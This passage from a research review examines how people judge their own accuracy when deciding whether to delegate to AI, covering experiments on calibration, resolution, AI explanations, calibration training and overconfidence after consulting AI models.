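| Average error on apartments delegated | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error overall | €335,426 | €183,929 |

About three-quarters of the fall in overconfidence came from lower confidence. The rest came from better pricing, though that improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Even with the plots, agents expected to be right three times as often as they were.

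The AI's average error across all apartments was €113,524, so agents who saw the plots would still have done much better by delegating everything. Choosing the better of agent and AI for each apartment would have reduced the error only a little further, to €92,450. In this task, an agent had far more to gain from knowing that the AI was better overall than from knowing which apartments were exceptions.

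Averages in euros also depend heavily on a few expensive apartments, and the bonus rewarded prices within 10 per cent rather than small errors in euros. Most of the extra delegation was in Munich and Berlin, where delegation rose by 37 and 31 percentage points. Avoiding a few very large errors there could account for much of the improvement. The researchers suspect that agents saw how much the AI's prices varied with location in those cities and concluded that apartments there were hard to price.

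### Did the agents just learn to price apartments?

The plots might have taught agents about prices rather than about their own ability. To test this, the researchers had each agent decide whether to delegate one of the four apartments before seeing any facts about it. Knowing which apartments she misjudges couldn't help an agent with this decision, because she couldn't tell whether this was one of them. But if she had learnt to price better, her error would be smaller when she kept the apartment. On these "uninformed" cases, average errors with and without the plots differed by only about €700.

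That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because agents kept only 77 of these apartments. Judging by the published standard errors, the true difference could be up to about €150,000 in either direction. The plots also didn't change how much weight agents gave each of the eight facts in their own prices, which is better evidence against learning.

In the same analysis, agents without the plots made errors about €139,000 larger on apartments they kept after seeing the facts than on apartments they kept without seeing the facts. With the plots, errors were about €35,000 smaller when agents had seen the facts. Both differences are uncertain, but they suggest that, without the plots, seeing the facts led agents to keep the wrong apartments. The plots may have mostly removed that effect, rather than making agents good at choosing which apartments to keep.

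The plots changed how agents saw themselves but didn't help them guess what price the AI would give, so the plots may have served mainly as a warning that pricing is complicated. People often believe they understand something until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and the researchers think the plots may have exposed a similar illusion. If so, a list of things that agents tend to overlook might work just as well.

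### Did better calibration improve delegation?

The researchers conclude that better calibration caused part of the improvement in delegation. They used a mediation analysis, which tries to separate the part of an effect that runs through an intermediate step from the part that doesn't. For the decision to delegate, it gave these results:

1. The plots reduced overconfidence by 14.1 percentage points.
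2. They raised the chance that an agent would delegate an apartment by 20.5 points, after adjustment for traits such as age and experience.
3. When the researchers added agents' predicted calibration to the equation, the remaining effect of the plots was 15.9 points.

The researchers attribute the difference between the last two figures, about 23 per cent of the extra delegation, to calibration. However, the unadjusted effect was only 13 points, and adjusting for personal traits doesn't usually change a randomised experiment's result that much. By the same method, calibration accounts for about 38 per cent of the reduction in errors on apartments that agents kept, though the margin of error runs from 21 to 133 per cent.

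Random assignment shows that the plots changed both calibration and delegation, but not that one change caused the other. The plots could also have affected delegation by increasing trust, for example. They raised agents' trust in the AI by almost one point on a seven-point scale, and the same method attributes 31 per cent of the extra delegation to trust. But trust didn't explain why agents became better at choosing what to delegate.

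The result for errors is also partly circular, because overconfidence scores depend on accuracy. An agent who prices badly will tend to have both a high score and large errors.

### Telling easy loans from hard ones

The second experiment tested resolution as well as calibration. The researchers recruited 200 finance and insurance workers and analysed responses from 152 after excluding those who hadn't paid attention. Each participant used facts such as income, job title and loan purpose to judge whether 30 borrowers had repaid loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. Participants knew that half the borrowers had defaulted. For every loan, they stated their confidence in themselves and in the AI, then chose whether to delegate.

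Participants who saw plots of the AI's logic were overconfident by 4.2 percentage points, compared with 11.8 for those who did not. They delegated 59.1 per cent of loans, compared with 53.5 per cent, and 66 per cent of predictions were correct, compared with 63.2 per cent (p = 0.042). That is one more correct prediction in about 36 loans. The mediation analysis attributes 57 per cent of this improvement, and 104 per cent of the extra delegation, to changes in confidence on individual loans. The second share exceeds 100 per cent because the estimated effect of everything else on delegation was slightly negative.

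To measure resolution, the researchers compared confidence on loans that an earlier group had found easy and hard:

| | Earlier group's accuracy | Confidence without plots | Confidence with plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Hard loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Difference (points) | 34.3 | 2.3 | 5.2 |

The plots more than doubled the gap in confidence between easy and hard loans, but the confidence gap was still less than a sixth of the gap in accuracy. The hard loans were also misleading, since the earlier group did worse than chance on them. People who had seen the plots still felt 61 per cent sure about the hard loans.

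Confidence also fell on the easy loans, where people went from about 11 points underconfident to 14. More than half the fall on hard loans therefore looks like a general loss of confidence. Only the remaining 2.9 points show that people got better at telling hard loans from easy ones.

The loans that participants judged without seeing any details support this reading. On these five of the 30 loans, the plots lowered confidence by about the same amount whether the loan was easy or hard, so something in the details must have prompted the extra doubt about hard loans. The plots' effects on delegation and accuracy were also clear only for the hard loans.

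A general loss of confidence helps people who are overconfident, as participants in both experiments were on average. But it could harm people who already doubt themselves too much, and the researchers warn that some experts may come to undervalue their abilities.

### When the AI's logic differs from one's own

Suppose a loan officer thinks it matters little whether an applicant is a new client, then sees that the AI weighs this heavily. She may wonder whether she has been misjudging new clients, and may delegate more of their applications to the AI. If the AI's logic had matched her own, it would have felt familiar and given her no reason to doubt herself. The researchers therefore expected the plots to lower people's confidence when they saw a difference and raise it when they saw a match.

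To find out, they asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the AI made predictions in a similar way to them. Among people who saw the plots and answered 6 or 7, confidence was about the same as in the group without plots, apart from a slight rise on easy loans. Among those who answered 5 or less, confidence was substantially lower, especially on hard loans, and calibration was better. The plots therefore seem to have helped mainly when people saw differences between the AI's reasoning and their own.

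But a 5 on this scale means slight agreement that the AI reasons as the respondent does. The group that supposedly saw a conflict with their own logic may have included many people who thought the AI's reasoning was fairly similar to theirs.

The comparison also isn't random, because people's own answers determined which group they were in. Suppose the plots lower everyone's confidence by five points. Without the plots, people who say the AI thinks like them would have been four points more confident than average, and the rest four points less. Compared with the group that saw no plots, the people who report a match will seem to have lost one point and the others nine, even though everyone lost five. The researchers recommend an experiment that varies how closely the AI's logic matches each participant's, and until someone runs it, the result is a plausible hypothesis.

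Even if disagreement does produce doubt, the doubt is useful only if the AI's logic is right. An AI might give weight to new clients because of a quirk in its training data, and the officer would then lose confidence in sound judgements. In the apartment experiment, the AI was much more accurate than the agents, so they could reasonably judge themselves against its logic. Neither experiment tested what happens when people see the logic of a model that is less accurate than they are.

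### Can a comfortable match hide shared mistakes?

If the alignment result is right, designers face a conflict. Explanations that match a person's reasoning make her more willing to accept a model's recommendations, as Giboney and colleagues found with lie-detection software. But those explanations may give her no reason to question a belief when the model's output agrees with it.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how people might combine their own evidence with a model's on a yes-or-no question. Suppose a loan officer reads a credit report and puts the odds of repayment at three to one, or 75 per cent. A model using the same report gives the same odds. The officer has learnt nothing new and should stay at 75 per cent. If she treats the model's estimate as independent, she will multiply the odds and arrive at nine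 to one, or 90 per cent. She makes the same decision and is right just as often, but she is now 15 points too confident in her judgement.

The effect on accuracy is usually small even when the two disagree. By Kong and colleagues' formula, someone who is right 76 per cent of the time alone and gives the AI full weight loses at most about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy by double-counting shared evidence, even if she already has all of the AI's evidence. As in Amin and colleagues' theory, a more capable AI can make such a person less accurate only if she already has more than half of its evidence.

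Distrusting the AI protects people from this. The researchers analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They estimate that people gave the AI's evidence about 28 per cent of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, a better AI could reduce accuracy only if the person already had more than about 86 per cent of its evidence. People actually had much less of it, and the AI's help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points.

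These results concern shared evidence, not matching explanations. An officer and a model could give the same reason after learning from different borrowers, and their agreement would then be some evidence that they are right. They could also give different reasons based on the same report. People may not ask where the agreement comes from. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who assumes that a wrong diagnosis is right because the AI agrees. An interface could then show how uncertain the AI is and prompt the radiologist to look for other evidence.

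Familiar explanations may be of little use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people used an AI's help to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information to what people were already using, and people's judgements hardly improved. The paper suggests running a pilot without explanations to find out what information people miss, then choosing explanations that supply it. For the loan officer, that could mean explaining the importance of new clients only if her past decisions show that she overlooks it.

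### Reasons for a particular answer

In both experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, people saw the AI's general logic but not its answer to the case at hand. In advice taking, an explanation usually comes with an answer and gives reasons for it. Such an explanation may help people notice a gap in their own reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. A formula determined which candidates were worth hiring from their ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and gave fit the most weight. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only the ratings for education and experience.

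For the first 20 candidates, participants also saw only those two ratings. For the next 20, they saw a personality fit rating too, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. Each time, participants made their own choice, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. Some saw no reasoning with the recommendation, some saw one line of reasoning and some saw three.

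| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same ratings | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when the person also knew fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from knowing fit (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People relied on the AI less once they knew something it didn't, but seeing its reasoning made this reduction smaller. They also gained less from their extra knowledge when they saw the reasoning, even though the researchers had told them where their advantage lay.

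The bottom row probably overstates the harm. The researchers measured each rise from the first 20 candidates to the second 20, and they report that reasoning slightly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information. People who saw reasoning therefore started from a higher level, which would make their later rise smaller even if they used their knowledge equally well. The change in agreement is clearer evidence, but the researchers used agreement to measure trust, so we don't know whether participants also became less sure of themselves.

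A field experiment found a similar problem. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition run by MIT Solve. Screeners worked alone, with a language model's recommendations, or with its recommendations and written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, people followed the AI more when it gave reasons, but their decisions were no better than with recommendations alone.

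*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, reports that when the AI, GPT-4, recommended rejecting a proposal on factual grounds, giving reasons made no difference to whether screeners followed it. When the grounds were a matter of judgement, and screeners had fewer facts to check the reasons against, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. The pattern was the same for the 72 experts, meaning people connected with MIT Solve as staff, sponsors or reviewers, as for the 156 other screeners.

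The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended rejecting a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly if it had given reasons. Reasons may help people who examine them, or people who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to look for evidence against it.

The versions of this research differ on whether explained advice was better than no advice. The 2025 conference paper reports that screeners did better with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with explanations. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a newer version finds that only recommendations without explanations improved decisions. It reports that explanations made people reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and that people overruled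 the AI less often when it was wrong. In both versions, adding explanations made people follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions. The panel's opinion is only a stand-in for a proposal's merit, though, since nobody yet knew how the ventures would turn out.

Case-by-case explanations do not always mislead people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports opposite results on two kinds of reasoning problem. In one experiment, 27 people tried to complete visual patterns, first alone, then with an AI's answer, then with an explanation as well. The answer raised their accuracy from 37 to 49.8 per cent. Adding the explanation left accuracy at about that level but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

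In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on 60 per cent of them. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw its written reasons scored 72.5 per cent. Seeing the reasons led people to accept the AI's correct answers more often (89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5) and to replace its wrong answers with the right ones more often (47.5 per cent, compared with 27.5). Each group had only 20 people, but the difference was large.

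The contrast most likely arose because people could check explanations of the logic questions more easily than explanations of the visual puzzles. An argument about a logic question uses the same words as the question, so a reader can compare them step by step and may find the flaw. A written account of a visual pattern, or a heat map of the parts that influenced the AI, is harder to test against the puzzle. Even on the logic questions, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

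## Can meta-knowledge be improved, and does working with AI weaken it?

Training can make people better calibrated, sometimes in under an hour. Researchers have had much less success in improving resolution, which people need to decide which cases to delegate. Access to an AI can make people far surer of their answers without making them more accurate. It is unclear whether this harms their self-knowledge in the long run, because most of the experiments were short and few tested people again without the AI.

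### What calibration training changes

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had participants complete 11 sessions of 200 judgements each. For each one, they chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and said how likely they were to be right. After each session, they saw how their confidence compared with their success rate and discussed the results for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several similar tasks and not at all to two others.

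Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) inferred from this speed that people had probably learnt simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. If so, the training wouldn't improve their resolution, which is their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Stone and Opel (2000) reported in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* that it had no effect on resolution.

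To see how much such an adjustment can help, suppose two loan officers each judge 80 per cent of their files correctly but feel 90 per cent sure on average. After training, both lower their confidence in every file by ten points. Before training, the first officer felt certain about half her files and got 90 per cent of them right. She felt 80 per cent sure of the rest and got 70 per cent of them right. Suppose also that a model is right 78 per cent of the time on both halves. Before training, she would have kept every file. Now she delegates the second half, because her confidence there has fallen below the model's accuracy, and overall accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent.

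The second officer feels equally sure of every file, so even if training changes her confidence, she can only keep them all or delegate them all. Calibration training can correct how many files an officer delegates, but it won't change which files she feels least sure about.

Less intensive training has had mixed results. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of their training took less than 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence. But Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found no improvement in two larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people. They note that the methods known to work usually involve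 intensive sessions with experienced instructors.

The longest-running evidence comes from *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, a study in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of events over three years. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy throughout, with overconfidence of only 3 per cent. Training and teamwork together reduced that to 1 per cent. So people can stay well calibrated for years, at least when they regularly put numbers on their confidence and the outcomes become known.

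### Can feedback improve resolution?

Stone and Opel compared two kinds of training, feedback about people's confidence and lessons about the subject. They showed slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history and asked them for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Between two rounds of 100 slides, some students received feedback on their calibration, some heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest did an unrelated task.

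| | Correct before | Correct after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, hard slides | 56.2% | 58.3% | 18.8 | 10.6 |
| Feedback, easy slides | 72.6% | 74.6% | 4.2 | −2.2 |
| Lecture, hard slides | 57.0% | 71.4% | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Lecture, easy slides | 73.9% | 81.1% | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Neither, hard slides | 58.2% | 60.4% | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| Neither, easy slides | 74.8% | 79.4% | 4.9 | 2.3 |

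Feedback reduced overconfidence by 8 points on the hard slides and 6 on the easy ones. This looks like a general loss of confidence, like the one finance workers showed after seeing an AI's logic. The lecture taught people about art but made them too sure of themselves on the easy slides, where their accuracy rose by 7 points and their confidence by about 14. A loan officer who takes a course on farm lending might likewise become better at judging farmers' applications but also more overconfident about them.

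The lecture also improved what Stone and Opel call discrimination, also known as resolution. But they measured how well people's probabilities separated earlier works from later ones, which mostly reflects knowledge of art. A student who learnt to recognise Impressionist paintings would score higher even if she still could not tell which of her answers were wrong.

Haddara and Rahnev (2022) tested resolution more directly in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*. Their 443 participants saw a grid of letters for half a second and judged whether it contained more Xs or more Os. Each person did this 330 times and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half learnt after every answer whether it was right.

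Feedback didn't improve resolution. Average meta-d′ was 1.23 with feedback and 1.33 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Feedback did help people match their general confidence to their ability, with a correlation between the two of 0.27 in the feedback group and close to zero in the other. But this benefit disappeared when the same people then judged, without feedback, whether a grid contained more red or blue circles. In a second experiment, 60 people judged letters 500 times a day for seven days, and feedback still made no difference to meta-d′.

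An officer who learnt only this much from feedback would know that she gets three files in ten wrong, but not which ones. However, the result may not apply to loans. People can't decide to see letters more clearly, and one grid looks much like another. Loan files differ in ways an officer can name, so if she finds that she misjudges half of her farmers and hardly any shopkeepers, she can start delegating the farmers' files. To find this out, she would need separate results for each type of client, not just an overall score.

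Some evidence suggests that feedback on people's confidence ratings works better than feedback on their answers. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which feedback on confidence ratings made people's self-assessments more accurate, even on a memory task they hadn't practised, though later researchers have criticised the findings. An organisation that can't improve its staff's resolution could instead use inversion and let the model choose the cases.

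### Does better calibration change how people use help?

The age-guessing and radiology studies couldn't show that good calibration causes people to use advice well, because the researchers measured calibration without changing it. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tried to change calibration. Students judged from five facts about a prospective juror whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could click a button to see the answer from a statistical equation that was right 77 per cent of the time.

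Overconfidence was hard to reduce. Telling students whether each answer was right didn't reduce it in the first experiment, and showing them a chart of their confidence and accuracy didn't reduce it in the second. For the third experiment, with 75 students, the researchers made the chart harder to ignore. Half the students had to recall their average confidence and accuracy from memory, then work out how much to raise or lower their confidence. In a separate check without the equation, this exercise lowered confidence and left accuracy about the same.

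| | No feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation's answer | 48% | 68% |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Correct | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 10 | 6 |

This is good evidence that overconfidence leads people to neglect useful help. Students who had recognised their overconfidence used the equation more and became more accurate, which narrowed the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Their average confidence stayed the same, perhaps because the equation's predictions were shown with confidence levels, which averaged 75 per cent.

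The feedback led students to consult the equation more often, but it didn't improve their resolution. In both groups, students were only about five points more confident when right than when wrong, and they would have done better by copying the equation every time. Afterwards, Sieck and Arkes asked students how often they had been right when their answer differed from the equation's. Students without feedback guessed 61 per cent on average, but had been right only about a quarter of the time. Those with feedback guessed 54 per cent, but had been right only about a fifth of the time.

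Ngai and Gilbert found a similar benefit with a simpler aid. Their participants had to remember which way to drag certain numbered circles on a screen. They could rely on memory and earn ten points per correct response, or set reminders, which earned fewer points per correct response but made them right about 97 per cent of the time. Someone who remembers 60 per cent of the circles should use reminders only when a correct response with them earns more than about six points. To choose well, people needed to know only how good their memory was overall, not which circles they would forget, so calibration was enough.

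In the first experiment, with 164 people, half predicted their score before each of five practice rounds and then saw their actual score. Their next predictions were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the other half. Most people used reminders too readily, but those who had practised predicting came closer to the best strategy. They accepted reminders worth 0.8 points less than that strategy required, compared with 1.6 points less for the others.

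In a second experiment, with 416 people, making predictions without seeing the scores didn't help, and telling people explicitly whether they had over- or underestimated themselves gave no benefit beyond showing them their scores. This time, however, the main measures planned in advance showed no improvement. The benefit appeared only in the size of people's errors, regardless of direction. Measuring size is sensible for training that should make some people more confident and others less so, but relying on it makes the result less certain. In an earlier experiment, similar training improved people's calibration without changing their use of reminders, possibly because they weren't paid for choosing well.

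### Training people with an AI present

Most calibration training took place without an AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial meant to help people who overrate themselves use an AI's advice. The 249 participants answered logic questions, saw an AI's suggestions and could then change their answers. They did two sets of six questions and estimated their score after each. The AI was right on four questions in each set. Between the sets, about half the participants took a four-question tutorial that gave the correct answers and explained any mistakes they had made.

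The researchers focused on 87 people who had misjudged their score on the first set and then taken the tutorial. The average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The effect on their answers seemed to depend on whether they had overestimated or underestimated themselves:

| | Overestimators, before | Overestimators, after | Underestimators, before | Underestimators, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
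| Correct overall | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

The overestimators' gains weren't significant by the strict standard He and colleagues set, but the underestimators' losses were. Underreliance seems to have risen sharply among the underestimators, who rejected the AI's correct answers 55 per cent of the time after the tutorial, up from 32 per cent. The researchers suggest that learning how good they were may have given them an illusion of superiority over the AI.

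But much of this pattern could be regression to the mean. Bad luck on the first six questions makes people more likely to be classed as overestimators, and good luck makes them more likely to be classed as underestimators, so the two groups' scores should converge even without a tutorial. They converged to 51 and 55 per cent, close to the overall average of 57 per cent. The improvement in self-estimates has the same weakness, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, and those estimates could only have got worse.

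Comparing people who took the tutorial with people who didn't avoids this problem, and it showed no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second set. Perhaps the tutorial helped some people and harmed others by similar amounts, as He and colleagues believe, but it may also have done very little.

The experiment also provided some evidence that overconfident people neglect advice. Overestimators switched to the AI's answer in 32 per cent of disagreements, compared with 53 per cent for people who judged themselves accurately. However, people estimated their scores after seeing the advice, and rejecting good advice would have lowered those scores. That would make them more likely to count as overestimators, even if their opinion of themselves had nothing to do with the rejection. Sieck and Arkes's experiment is stronger evidence because they changed people's confidence first.

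A different approach is to prompt people to think about their own thinking while they work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two professional briefs with an AI. For the first brief, about half used an interface that asked them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI produced a draft. These people wrote better first briefs than the others, and also did better on the second, which they wrote without the prompts. There was some evidence that they remembered more about the topics three days later.

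The prompts were about planning, and nobody had to judge whether they or the AI would do better, so the improvement is not evidence that the writers knew their limits better. Their ratings are more relevant, because the group that wrote better briefs found the AI less helpful and the work more demanding. People who judge a way of working by how easy it feels may prefer the one that gives worse results.

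### Does AI make people less willing to say "I don't know"?

Someone with good self-knowledge will sometimes decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice changes this. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

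In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The second design, with 812 people, also measured confidence and gave a financial stake to some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | No AI | AI | No AI, with stakes | AI, with stakes |
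|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (out of 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Without the AI or the stakes, people's average confidence was close to their accuracy. With the AI, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 66 points. Accuracy also fell by 18 points, so many people must have given the AI's wrong answer to questions they could have got right alone, as well as guessing where they would otherwise have declined to answer.

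The stakes led people to consult the AI a little less and get more answers right, but hardly anyone with access to it declined. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question. People with the AI then declined 8 per cent of the time and people without it 41 per cent. Displaying the AI's answer automatically had much the same effect as letting people request it.

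People were too willing to guess even without the AI. When a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, it pays to answer only if you are more than 50 per cent sure. In the 812-person experiment, people with money at stake and no AI were 38 per cent confident on average but declined only about a fifth of the questions.

The rise in confidence may mean that participants misjudged the AI more than themselves. Someone who can't remember a uniform's colour and asks an AI is relying on the AI's knowledge, and 76 per cent confidence would be about right if the AI were correct three times in four. Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions to make the AI fail, so the results don't show how often people would be misled in ordinary use. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

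### Do people become surer of themselves?

Confidence in an answer is different from confidence in oneself, and there is some evidence that AI advice raises both. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people planned events such as a dinner party or a camping trip. In the first of two experiments, 200 people could choose whether to see an AI's plan. Those who asked for it tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

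The researchers had deleted an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. Their higher confidence may still have been partly justified, since a detailed plan is often a better one. The confidence question was also ambiguous, because it asked how confident people had been in planning the event, which could include the help they had received. The researchers would have needed to ask participants how well they could plan the next event alone, and then have them do it, to find out whether they had mistaken the AI's ability for their own.

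Whether confidence rises faster than accuracy seems to depend largely on how good the advice is. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate but more confident, even after making errors. The students in Sieck and Arkes's study had a helper that was usually right, and when they used it more, their accuracy rose while their confidence did not change. The risk of overconfidence is greatest when people can't tell whether their helper is reliable.

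### What happens without the AI?

Neither the film questions nor the event plans can show whether the extra confidence lasts, because participants who used the AI didn't then repeat the task without it. Kewenig and colleagues removed their planning prompts for the second brief, but the writers still had the AI.

There is more evidence on whether skill lasts. Kewenig and colleagues review large field studies in which students tended to do better with an AI and worse once they lost it, for example in closed-book exams. They also cite a workplace where early gains from AI hid a decline in expert judgement until later. But people who practised with an AI writing tool that showed them good examples later wrote better cover letters unaided, and ChatGPT's arrival had no significant effect on grades at one large American university. Kewenig and colleagues also warn that publication bias and differences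 between studies make any general conclusion premature.

A loss of skill could damage people's meta-knowledge even if their opinion of their own ability never changed. Suppose an officer used to judge 80 per cent of farmers' applications correctly, and then delegated them all for two years. If lack of practice has reduced her accuracy to 70 per cent but she still believes it is 80 per cent, she has become overconfident by ten percentage points. She has no way to notice, because she no longer decides any applications herself.

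None of these researchers followed people at work for months and compared their confidence with their unaided accuracy before and after they began using an AI. Most ran single sessions with students or people recruited online. The forecasting competition shows that researchers can track calibration for years, but it didn't involve AI. A bank could collect such data by having officers record a decision and a confidence rating on a few randomly chosen files each month before they see the model's answer. It could then give officers their results for each type of client and test whether this feedback improves resolution.
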